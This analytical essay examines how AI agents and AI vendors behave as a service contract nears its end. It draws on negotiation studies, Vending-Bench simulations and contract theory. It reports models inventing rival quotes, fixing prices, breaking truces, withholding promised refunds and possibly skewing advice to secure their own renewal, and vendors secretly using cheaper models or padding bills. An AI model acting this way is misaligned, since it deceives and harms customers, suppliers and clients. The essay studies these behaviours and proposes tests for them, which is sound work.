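Only five of the ten comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. The six configurations that averaged fewer than 3.5 messages closed almost no deals, with or without a countdown. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen used up their time on reasoning. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 may simply have negotiated badly, but long messages could explain much of its record, since without reasoning its messages averaged 208 words and took 83 seconds each at the simulated speaking pace.

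GPT-5 can negotiate when the limit is a number of messages. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), it negotiated to buy a property from business students over up to six rounds, and 92 per cent of the 89 sessions ended in a deal.

A high closing rate is not always good, because a deal can be worth less to the two sides together than walking away. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B's last offers were worth a combined total of about 9,100 points without the countdown and about 6,500 with it, compared with 9,000 if the two sides had walked away.

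These agents mostly failed to respond to a deadline, whereas the theory of last periods predicts that they will exploit one. If the retailer's agent lost several deals in January, the retailer could easily conclude that it was exploiting the deadline, when the cause might be that it had no clock. The experiment also lasted minutes and had no human comparison, so it provides little evidence about how an agent treats a date that is weeks away.

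### Bluffing when there is no next deal

Language models often mislead the other side when they bargain once with a stranger. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents haggle over cheap groceries for up to six rounds. In some trials, only one agent knew the lowest price the seller would take and the highest the buyer would pay. GPT-5.2 then rated that agent's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 in these trials, close to 1, the score for claims that are misleading but technically true.

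The misleading claims didn't get better deals for the side that made them. When the seller was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and knew both sides' limits, the uninformed buyer took 70 per cent of the surplus. The side that didn't know the other's limit made more ambitious demands, and the informed side drifted towards them. Training the models for profit made them stronger bargainers but also less honest. A vendor that trains its agent on the prices it obtains may therefore get more bluffing throughout the contract.

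In *PieArena*, the rate of lies was about 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 32 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in single figures or the low teens for xAI's models.

Neither experiment reports a comparison between a one-off deal and a continuing relationship. The models bluffed when there was no later penalty, but they might bluff just as much if there were one. An experimenter could test this by telling the agents they will bargain again next month and changing nothing else.

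### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods, unlike most bargaining experiments, which use invented ones. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100, told Claude in short interviews what they would sell, what they wanted to buy and how their agent should negotiate. For a week the agents posted offers and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting them.

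The market ran in four parallel versions. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. Participants actually exchanged goods in only one of the all-Opus versions, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Opus also completed about two more deals per person. The price estimates cover only completed sales, so they may partly reflect which deals each model found.

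Participants did not clearly notice a difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. This is weak evidence that nobody could tell the difference, because with so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the preference to be statistically significant.

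Other studies disagree about how much the choice of model matters. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that larger models bargained better, though the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between model size and results.

Project Deal does not provide evidence of an end-of-contract effect. Anthropic did not vary the closing date, and it reports no comparison between deals made early and late in the week. The traders were also colleagues who would meet again after the market closed, and some had asked their agents to be nice. The experiment is still relevant to the end of a contract because it suggests that if a vendor saved money by switching to a weaker model in January, the retailer might pay more for its stock without feeling badly served. This is an inference, since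 Anthropic's participants were individuals trading household goods, while the retailer has purchasing records to check.

### A supply contract about to expire

Suppose the retailer's contract with its kettle supplier also expires on 31 January, and the AI agent has to negotiate the next one. None of the experiments above tested this situation, so any conclusions we draw from them about it are inferences.

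The first danger is that the agent lets the contract lapse. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where models ran a simulated online business for a year, they never returned to 10.9 per cent of the supplier negotiations they opened. They nearly always reached a deal in the negotiations they concluded. Agents may also need more rounds than theory suggests. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers and suppliers took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical 1.25. The retailer's agent would need to start early and be told reliably how much time is left.

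The supplier can use the deadline too. If the retailer has no other source of kettles, the supplier gains by waiting until 30 January and calling its price final. The retailer's best protection is a real quote from another supplier, which gives it a better alternative if the talks fail. An invented quote is a poor substitute because, if the supply contract is renewed, the supplier has another year to discover the lie. Models have nevertheless invented quotes in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business.

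The approaching end of the AI contract can also make honest promises less credible. In November, the agent might win a discount by promising a large order in March. In late January, a supplier that knows the agent is about to leave has reason to doubt the same promise, even if the retailer means to keep it. A written commitment from someone who will still be at the shop in March would make the promise credible again.

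### Negotiating the agent's own replacement

In the talks over the AI service itself, the retailer has to decide before 31 January if it wants to avoid a gap in service. Suppose a rival vendor charges $5,000 a month, and moving to it costs $6,000 and takes three weeks. The retailer would then need to start the move by about 10 January. The first year with the rival would cost $66,000, so the retailer would pay its present vendor up to $5,500 a month to stay. If the retailer waited until 31 January, three weeks without service might cost it a further $9,000, and it would then pay up to $6,250 a month to stay. The present vendor could therefore gain up to $750 a month by delaying its renewal offer, although a vendor that hopes to keep the client for years has a reason not to.

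The AI agent could affect these talks even if nobody asked it to negotiate. The retailer might have it summarise the year's complaints, compare rival vendors or estimate how long a handover would take. The vendor, unlike the agent, has a fee to lose, and it controls much of what the agent reads and how it works. On 5 January, a handover estimate of six weeks instead of three would rule out a rival.

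An agent might also favour its own renewal without prompting from the vendor, because its objective depends on continued operation or because it imitates stories of workers who face replacement. PropensityBench included threats of replacement, but its tasks did not involve renewal talks. To check for this bias, the retailer could ask the agent to rank the same vendors twice, with only the name of the agent's own service changed the second time, and see whether the order differs.

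## Pricing and customer service up to a fixed closing date

The retailer's agent can cut a price or refuse a refund without anyone else's agreement, so an end date could change its pricing and customer service more easily than its negotiations. In the experiment closest to a twelve-month contract, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for exactly one year.

### A business that stops on day 365

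*Vending-Bench 2* is a benchmark from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents in simulated and real shops. A model starts with $500 and one vending machine. It searches for wholesalers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and receives refund requests from customers. The site costs $2 a day, and the business closes early if the model fails to pay that fee for more than ten days in a row. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

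The model is scored on its bank balance after a year. Its instructions state that it will be "judged solely" on that balance and that unrealised profits do not count. Commentators on runs from spring 2026 quote a blunter instruction, to "do whatever it takes". Comparisons between runs with different wording need some caution, because a single sentence can make a cooperative model defect habitually.

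The score gives no value to the business's future after day 365, so a refund paid on day 363 lowers it but losing customers after the end date does not. Under these rules, it is sensible to stop ordering stock near the end, sell what is left and collect the coins from the machine, because they don't reach the bank account until the model collects them.

The closing date may matter less for refunds than it seems to. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price among the things that affect sales in its simulation, but not how the shop treated its earlier customers. If refusing a refund never reduces later sales, it is as profitable on day 10 as on day 360.

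In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email, trade and pay one another, but each has its own score. *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's part in Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, quotes an instruction that only the most profitable agents would "be allowed to continue operating" after the year. An agent under that instruction has something to gain after day 365 if it ranks high enough, so the Arena is not a clean test of behaviour in a last period.

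### Conduct by model through 2026

In February, according to the fan site Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund and never sent it. It told a supplier that it bought "exclusively" from them, although it had also ordered from competitors, and got a 40 per cent price cut. In the Arena, it persuaded all three rivals to join a price agreement. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the model steered rivals towards expensive suppliers.

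Later models did not get steadily better or worse. The table covers two kinds of conduct that Andon's 2026 posts describe for most of these models.

| Model | Claims to suppliers | Price agreements with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Invented rival prices | Organised one with all three rivals |
| GPT-5.5 | Quoted real prices | Accepted none in five games |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No deception found | Joined some, less often than earlier Claude models |
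| Claude Fable 5 | Invented a lower rival quote | Started every one in five games |
| Claude Opus 5 | Invented rival bids | Proposed or joined them in all six games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Invented rival prices | Considered and rejected them about thirty times |
| GPT-6 Sol | Invented a rival quote | None |
| Grok 4.7 | Invented a rival price | None |

In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but earned less, and it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. When it turned down a price agreement, it seemed to do so more to avoid a penalty than because it objected to the agreement. A model with that motive might behave worse when it expects no penalty, as it might after a final audit.

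Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports on other business simulations, in which Fable 5 fixed prices in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if both models were equally likely to fix prices. Fable 5 also considered not paying a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". It may treat real customers differently, so refusing refunds in a simulation is weaker evidence that it would refuse them in a real shop.

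Misconduct was not necessary for a high score. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515, and never lied. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives the company's estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000. The best model therefore earned only about a quarter of what was available, and better buying and stocking would bring in far more than withholding refunds.

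The same September post gives the day of some of the lies. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. On day 6 of one run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for sodas, when it was paying $1.35 and had asked its current supplier for $1.00 without success. The new supplier matched the false quote. On day 200 of another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices. On day 303, Grok 4.7 claimed that another wholesaler charged $2.45 for a product that cost $2.55 there.

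These are selected examples, so they can't show whether lying became more common during the year. But they do show that the model lied as early as day 6, when it had 359 days left and a supplier that discovered the lie could have charged it more for nearly all of them.

### The refund figures for Opus 5

In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 played six Arena games, and the press reported that it had broken truces and refused refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes the main figures to Andon. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across the six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Opus 5 earned its record balance of $11,182 running a vending machine alone, but the article presents it as a result of competition. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, puts the July Arena balances at about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200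 for Kimi K3.

Refusing refunds saved Opus 5 very little. If the $655 covers all six games, GPT-5.6 Sol paid about $109 in refunds per game, or 1.5 per cent of its final balance.

According to reports from July, Opus 5's refund approval rate had fallen to 10 per cent by the end, against 71 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are hard to reconcile with the amounts paid. If GPT-5.6 Sol's $655 met 71 per cent of its claims by value, those claims came to about $923. Approving 10 per cent of similar claims would have cost Opus 5 about $92, nearly eleven times what it paid, and a higher rate earlier in the year would have cost more. Opus 5 may have approved refunds that it never sent, as Opus 4.6 did. The rates and totals may also come from different runs, or the two models may have received very different claims.

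Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds over six simulated years, equal to two or three refunds of the size that Opus 4.6 withheld. That is too little for the amount customers received to have fallen much as day 365 approached. Opus 5 may have become less willing to agree to refunds, but it hardly ever paid them in any month.

If refund approvals did fall, the agents' experience is a better explanation than the closing date. TechRepublic reports that in one run Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. Agents could also write to the management, but every message got the same automatic reply, saying the report "may or may not be acted upon", and nobody intervened. An agent that refuses a few customers and sees nothing happen has a reason to refuse more, however much of the year is left. Opus 4.6 also seems to have thought of refusal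 as a policy for the whole year. Claude World quotes its closing review, in which it credited "refund avoidance" with saving hundreds of dollars "over the year".

### Why a price floor needs a future

An end effect is more likely to show up in a price agreement, because keeping to one is worthwhile only while everyone expects to keep profiting from it. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of an Arena game in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

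Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest machine, which is close to how Andon Labs describes Arena customers. If all three sellers keep to $2.15, each sells 10 bottles and earns $6.50 a day. A seller that cuts its price to $2.14 sells all 30 and earns $19.20, a gain of $12.70. If the others respond the next day with a price war that wipes out everyone's profit, that seller gives up $6.50 on each remaining day. Undercutting is therefore profitable if one day remains afterwards, but not if two remain, because the lost profit would total $13.

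The price floor should survive until the last two days on these numbers, but backward induction from those days implies that it never holds. If models behave more like experienced human players, the floor would hold for most of the year and fail near the end. Buyers gain from a known closing date in both cases, because sellers have to compete once they can no longer punish one another for cutting prices.

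Sol's behaviour fits this account only if the agreement came in the final days. Another possible explanation is that Sol cared about its rank. TechRepublic reports that each model's July instructions were to make more money than the others. Keeping to the price floor adds $6.50 a day to all three balances and leaves the ranking unchanged, while one day of undercutting puts Sol $19.20 ahead of both rivals. The price war that follows costs all three the same amount, so Sol keeps its lead. An agent that cares only about rank should break any such agreement on its first day, regardless of when the agreement is made.

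TechRepublic counted eleven truces broken by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. These counts depend partly on how many truces each model entered, and Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in every game. The share of its truces that each model broke would be a better measure of trustworthiness.

One of the reported truces lasted twelve days, so the closing date could explain that breach only if the models made the truce around day 350. But Opus 5 averages roughly two breaches a game, and those could all have come in the last week. Without the day of each breach, the figure of eleven is evidence that Opus 5 breaks its word, but not that it does so because the year is ending.

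### Pricing programs with no last day

Economists studied collusion between pricing programs before language models could run a shop. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other. Each program tried prices at random at first and kept a table of how profitable each price had been after each combination of recent prices. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate.

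After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the two pricing programs charged well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back over several rounds. This matching cut punished the first program and made undercutting unprofitable. When the researchers gave future profits less weight, prices fell, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

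These programs could not have reacted to a closing date, because they based their prices on recent prices, not on the number of rounds left, and the method assumed that the market would continue indefinitely. The same may be true of much of the older pricing software in use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Stephanie Assad and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations, a market with no approaching end date, and found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted such software.

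A language model can read the end date in a contract. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put agents based on GPT-4 into a market like Calvano's. The agents reached high prices without the long training that Calvano's algorithms needed, and their written plans mentioned the danger of a price war. Small changes to the instructions affected how high the prices went. But the agents were instructed to seek long-run profit and were not told of a last round, so they had good reason to protect future profits.

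In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Kushal Agrawal and colleagues found that selling agents colluded more when they could message each other, and that urgent demands from a superior also affected how much they colluded. Such demands are a little closer to a deadline, but urgency alone doesn't tell agents when the market will end. To test the prediction about buyers, an experimenter would run the Fish market twice, once with a stated last round and once without, and see whether prices fall in the final rounds only when the last round is stated.

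The end of the retailer's AI contract affects pricing less than the last round of a game would, because the shop and its competitors stay open on 1 February. A competitor can still punish a January price cut by undercutting the shop's prices, whatever software sets them next. An agreement on prices would weaken only if the agent's objective covered only results up to 31 January.

Adding a terminal value for future profits can correct a short horizon and give the agent a reason to treat customers well in January. But it also gives the agent a reason to preserve a profitable understanding with a competitor, so the client would also need to forbid price agreements outright. A general sense of the law may not be enough. Fable 5, for example, called price-fixing unethical and illegal, then tried to arrange it later in the same run.

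### A comparison that would settle it

Andon could plot refund approvals, false quotes and broken truces by day for all its existing runs. A jump in the last two weeks would suggest that the approaching end affects the agents' behaviour, but because every run lasts a year, the jump could also be an effect of experience.

A better experiment would save an agent on day 350 of a run, with its notes, messages, stock and money, and make two copies. One would keep the original closing date, and the other would learn that the business will continue for another year. Both would then receive the same refund claims and offers from rivals. Since the copies share everything up to that point, any consistent difference in their conduct must come from the stated closing date. A third copy with no stated closing date would show whether the model assumes one when nobody mentions it.

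The simulation should also include regular customers who buy less after a refusal, so that agents lose sales if they refuse claims early. Another version could deduct unpaid claims from the final balance. If refusals rose towards the closing date under the original scoring but not when unpaid claims were deducted, the likely cause would be an objective that ends at the closing date.

Running twenty pairs of copies for 15 days would add only about $170 to the cost of the original runs. Andon reports that a simulated year with GPT-6 Sol costs $104 in model fees, or about $4.30 for 15 days if the expense is spread evenly. The pairs should come from several simulated years, because twenty pairs copied from one agent would all share its habits.

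### When late price cuts are right

Falling prices can be a misleading sign of an end-of-contract effect, because a good retailer also cuts prices as time runs out. Suppose a retailer has one Christmas lamp left and four weeks to sell it. One shopper a week considers the lamp, and the most that shopper will pay is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20. If no shopper buys the lamp, a clearance firm will pay $4 for it.

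In the last week, the best price is halfway between $20 and the $4 the shop can fall back on, which is $12. The lamp then has a 40 per cent chance of selling, so at the start of that week it is worth

0.4 × $12 + 0.6 × $4 = $7.20.

With two weeks left, a lamp that doesn't sell that week is still worth that $7.20 to the shop, so the best price is halfway between $7.20 and $20, or $13.60. Working backwards this way gives the first column of prices below. The other columns repeat the calculation for a lamp that will be worthless afterwards and for a plain lamp that sells all year and so is worth $14 to keep.

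| Weeks left | Worth $4 afterwards | Worth $0 afterwards | Worth $14 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $15.35 | $14.83 | $17.58 |
| 3 | $14.62 | $13.91 | $17.42 |
| 2 | $13.60 | $12.50 | $17.23 |
| 1 | $12.00 | $10.00 | $17.00 |

The price cuts on the Christmas lamp are efficient because each week without a sale leaves fewer chances to find a buyer, and a shopper who would pay $12 values the lamp more than the clearance firm does. Asking $15.35 in the last week would reduce the chance of a sale from 40 per cent to about 23 per cent.

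An agent that learned its pricing in Vending-Bench would follow the column for worthless stock, because nothing left in the machine after day 365 counts there. On the Christmas lamp, that mistake costs the retailer about 13 cents on average, out of an expected $11.78. On the plain lamp it costs $2.45, reducing the lamp's expected worth from $14.45 to $12, because in the last week the agent would ask $10 for a lamp worth $14 to keep.

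Opus 4.8 kept notes with names such as "endgame_plan". Such notes could contain anything from a schedule for running down stock to a decision to stop answering customers, so a plan for the last few weeks is not suspicious in itself.

### Evidence from real shops and service desks

Real shops run by AI agents have so far shown a different weakness. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Employees talked it into discounts, and it gave some goods away. In the instructions it published, Anthropic told Claude to make a profit and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, but set no closing date. A kiosk that Claude ran at the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2025 also lost money, and Futurism reports that it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

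The contrast with the simulations may be partly because real customers can argue, complain to colleagues and come back the next day. But the project also used a much older model than the ones that refused refunds in 2026, which may explain the difference just as much. Neither shop was a test of how an agent behaves when it knows it has little time left.

Published figures from service desks do not show whether agents handle refund claims differently as a contract nears its end. Salesforce's advertised resolution rate, for example, is an average from its own help site, where no outside client's contract is running out. A useful record would list, for each valid refund claim, the decision, whether the money arrived and how many days the contract had left. It would also need to cover clients whose contracts end in different months, to rule out seasonal causes.

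Andon Labs' shops could provide a record of how agents set prices and treat customers as a fixed closing date approaches. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) describes seven physical machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where agents choose the stock, suppliers and prices and take requests from customers. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the work had grown to include AI-run stores and cafes by June 2026. If some of these sites have agreements with fixed end dates, the operators could tell the agents at half of those sites the date, withhold it from the rest, and compare how the two groups treat customers in the final month.

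## AI service contracts as a principal-agent problem

The vendor fits the classical model of moral hazard better than the AI agent does, because the vendor earns a fee, pays for the work and makes choices that the client cannot see. In the retailer's case, the vendor decides which model answers a complaint, how much computing that model may use, whether anything checks the answer before it goes out, and how many support staff are available when the agent fails.

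Buyers sometimes receive something other than the model they chose. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from the models Meta had released. The cause could have been compression, a software fault or a deliberate attempt to save money. The test did not examine contract dates.

### The last two months

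Suppose the retailer pays the vendor $3,000 a month. Proper work costs the vendor $2,000 a month, and shirking costs it nothing. If the vendor shirks, the retailer notices at the end of the month with probability 0.5 and dismisses it. A dismissed vendor keeps that month's fee but loses all later ones. The contract will not be renewed, and no other client hears what happened.

In the last month, the vendor earns $1,000 by working and $3,000 by shirking, so it shirks. In the second-to-last month, working earns $1,000 and secures the final $3,000, for a total of $4,000. Shirking earns $3,000 and leaves a 50 per cent chance of the final $3,000, for an average of $4,500, so the vendor shirks again. In the third-to-last month, the vendor can expect $4,500 from the remaining two months if it keeps the contract. Working earns $1,000 and secures that $4,500, for a total of $5,500, while shirking earns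 $3,000 and leaves a 50 per cent chance of it, for an average of $5,250. The vendor therefore works in that month, and in every earlier one.

The table repeats the calculation for a retailer that notices shirking 70 per cent of the time. Figures are in thousands of dollars and include the expected value of later months.

| Month | Work (50% detection) | Shirk (50% detection) | Work (70% detection) | Shirk (70% detection) |
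|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 1 | **3** | 1 | **3** |
| Second to last | 4 | **4.5** | **4** | 3.9 |
| Third to last | **5.5** | 5.25 | **5** | 4.2 |

With better detection, the vendor shirks only in the last month.

A general rule follows. Let *F* be the fee, *c* the cost of effort, *p* the probability of detection and *W* the continuation value. Working is worth *F* − *c* + *W*, and shirking is worth *F* + (1 − *p*)*W*. Working is at least as good when

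*c* ≤ *pW*.

Effort is worthwhile when it costs no more than the detection probability multiplied by the continuation value, *W*. If the detection probability is 50 per cent, *W* must be at least $4,000. *W* is $4,500 two months before the final month, $3,000 one month before it and zero in the final month.

Unlike cooperation in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the vendor's effort does not unravel back to the start, because the contract obliges the retailer to keep paying unless it catches the vendor shirking. A retailer free to leave would drop the vendor before the two months of low effort. The vendor would then have a new last month, so the retailer would want to leave before that one too, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier month back to February.

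### Fees, renewal and invisible cuts

The current month's fee cancels out of the rule, but later fees make up *W*. If the retailer bargained the fee down to $2,000, the cost of the work, the vendor would shirk all year. Its continuation value could never reach the $4,000 needed to deter shirking, because even a vendor that shirked every month would expect to gain less than that before being caught. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI?* quotes the general result that, under moral hazard, the principal has to leave the agent some profit (a rent) to get proper work.

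Raising the fee is an expensive way to get the vendor to work in the second-to-last month. At 50 per cent detection, the fee would have to be at least $4,000, which adds $12,000 over the year. Raising detection to 70 per cent has the same effect, so the retailer should prefer better checks if they cost less than $12,000 over the year. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the client keep such checks affordable by running a quick, cheap test on everything and paying for a detailed inspection only where the first result makes one worthwhile.

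The prospect of renewal can also keep the vendor working through the last month. A new twelve-month contract on the original terms would be worth $14,500 to the vendor, so a chance of about 28 per cent of getting one is enough, provided that the retailer would refuse to renew if it caught the vendor shirking.

The rule also implies that a vendor will not cut everything at once. Suppose support staff and automatic checks of the agent's answers each cost $500 a month. The retailer would notice missing staff immediately, so the vendor would keep them while its continuation value was at least $500, which is until the last month. If the retailer noticed missing checks only one time in twenty, the vendor would need a continuation value of $10,000 to keep them, which it has only in roughly the first four months. The visible parts of the service could look sound in December even though the vendor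 had stopped checking answers by June.

### Paying for quality

So far the vendor has chosen only whether to work. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026), the vendor chooses which model to use and how many tokens to spend on each task. The client sees only the accuracy of the result and pays the vendor a share α of the result's value.

They assume that accuracy rises quickly with the first tokens and then levels off:

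accuracy = *M*(1 − e^(−*kx*)),

where *x* is the number of tokens, *M* the highest accuracy the model can reach and *k* the speed at which it gets there. If each token costs *c*, the vendor's best choice is

*x* = (1/*k*) ln(α*Mk*/*c*).

When α is below *c*/(*Mk*), even the first token costs more than it earns, so the vendor spends nothing. Sreenivas and Larson treat the tokens that reasoning models use before producing any correct answers as a fixed cost. If the stronger model needs a larger share to be worth running, the vendor starts with the cheap model as its share rises and switches to the stronger one at some threshold, provided the threshold is below 100 per cent.

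The switch can be abrupt. For two small Llama models on a set of mathematics problems, the threshold is a share of about 37 per cent. On the paper's fitted values, the vendor's accuracy jumps at that threshold from about 47 to 70 per cent, while its token use falls from about 695 to 592 per question, because the larger model is more accurate and uses fewer tokens. A client that measured effort by counting tokens would wrongly conclude that the vendor was making less effort.

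The client gains from paying enough to trigger the switch. If only the small model existed, the client's best offer would be a share of about 14 per cent, which would leave the client about 37 points of value per question out of a possible 100. Offering 37 per cent, which triggers the switch, leaves the client about 45 points.

To test the theory, Sreenivas and Larson had a learning program act as the vendor. It chose models and token budgets by trial and error over 2,000 rounds of real questions, without access to the formulas. In the ten pairings with a predicted threshold, the program switched models within about 16 per cent of that threshold. In the other four, it learned to stay with one model, as predicted. A second program acted as the client and learned to offer a share close to the theoretical best.

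These results show that simple learners can find the predicted behaviour, but not how often real vendors switch. The researchers set the stronger model's price themselves, mostly at levels that would produce a threshold. They also assume that the client can measure accuracy immediately and at no cost.

Under that assumption, an end date makes no difference. The vendor is rewarded for each job separately, so it has the same reason to do the last one well as the first. The continuation value matters only for effort that current payments do not reward.

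### Paying by the token

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, point out that payment per token gives a provider an incentive to secretly run a cheaper model, because it can charge the same price and keep the difference. They propose paying according to the quality of the text.

A provider that charges by the token can also overcharge without changing the text, by misreporting how many tokens the model generated. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four, and the client would see the same word. They prove that only a price proportional to the number of characters removes this incentive.

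A price per character would still reward padding. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested five ways a provider could secretly lengthen a model's answers. All five raised the bill substantially but left the answers about as useful.

The rule for effort also applies to padding, with the gain from padding replacing the cost of effort. Padding becomes more attractive as the continuation value falls. The method of payment would then determine what an end-of-contract effect looks like. A vendor on a flat fee saves money in January by using less computing, so its answers might become shorter or worse, while a vendor paid per token earns more by making answers longer. Neither study tested this prediction near an end date.

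Artola Velasco and colleagues also note that in the standard theory the principal designs the contract, whereas AI providers set their own prices. Most clients can only accept those prices or go elsewhere. The retailer is probably too small to persuade a large vendor to adopt a payment rule from contract theory.

### Contracts the client can leave at any time

Many AI services have no fixed end date. The client pays as it goes, or subscribes and cancels when it likes. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) show that payment rules that work for a fixed term can fail when the client is free to leave.

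A flat monthly fee does not reward the vendor for using the better model, no matter when the client leaves. Payment per success also fails to do so if the client leaves after its first success, because the vendor receives one payment however many attempts it needs. The vendor therefore wants the cheapest way to reach a success. In the benchmark data that the paper uses, Claude Opus 4.1 solves 61 per cent of coding tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solves 50 per cent, but Opus costs 3.4 times as much per attempt. A vendor that uses Opus therefore spends about 2.8 times as much, on average, to reach its first success. The client loses fairly little if the vendor uses Sonnet, since it waits for an average of two attempts instead of 1.6.

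A third rule pays a large sum only if every task succeeds. For a fixed number of tasks, this rule gets the client the better model at the lowest expected payment. But if the client leaves at the first failure, every contract ends with a failure, so the vendor never collects the sum and has no reason to pay for the better model.

Under the contract that works, a departing client pays the vendor a fixed sum if the results are at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheap one, and nothing otherwise. With the two Claude models, the vendor must have solved at least about 55.5 per cent of the tasks to be paid. Velasevic and colleagues prove that no other contract achieves the same with a smaller maximum payment.

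That maximum can still be high, for example when the client might leave after a single task. One result is weak evidence of which model produced it, so the payment for a success has to be large enough that an 11-point higher success rate covers the extra cost of Opus. An honest vendor would then receive, on average, nearly four times what the task cost it. Many clients would do better to accept the cheaper model.

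The strict version can also penalise an honest vendor, which would lose its payment 39 per cent of the time if the client left after one task. The client can loosen the test to limit this risk, but it then has to offer a larger payment.

The theorem compares only two policies, the promised one and one particular alternative, so it does not rule out other behaviour near the end of a contract. Suppose the vendor uses Opus for 100 tasks and solves 61 of them. It could then fail the next nine and still pass the test, so it might switch to the cheap model for the final weeks without much risk. Velasevic and colleagues found that a contract aimed at one alternative often, but not always, deters others. A client worried about the last month could name "good work through December, then the cheap model" as the alternative. The test would then depend only on January's results.

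### When language models face the cost themselves

In all of this work, the party that has to make the effort is a firm or a simple learning program. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) puts language models in that position in a team game. Each of two agents has a list of options, one of which is dangerous, and only the other agent can find out which one. To find out, that other agent must pay a fee *k* and give up a sure reward of 0.35 for its own work.

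In the main test, scripted partners ensured that a look-up always brought success, which earned the team 1 point. The model received a share α of that point. Looking up the danger raised the model's own score only if α exceeded 0.35 + *k*, although the team gained whenever 0.35 + *k* was below 1. With a fee *k* of 0.10, the model needed a 45 per cent share to break even.

Each of five models made 3,015 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was 5 percentage points below break-even and always helped when it was 5 points above. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra was almost as precise. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9 per cent of the cases where helping lowered its own score, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3 per cent. Both Claude models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so they had not miscalculated. In some of their written explanations, they acknowledged the loss and gave priority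 to keeping the other agent from the dangerous option.

Fable 5 was less generous in the full game, where its partner was another model and both had to pass on and use the information. It looked up the danger 55.6 per cent of the time when this was free and 5.6 per cent when the fee was 0.15. Sol still did so 98.9 per cent of the time at that fee. A retailer who saw only the first test would have misjudged which model works harder for others.

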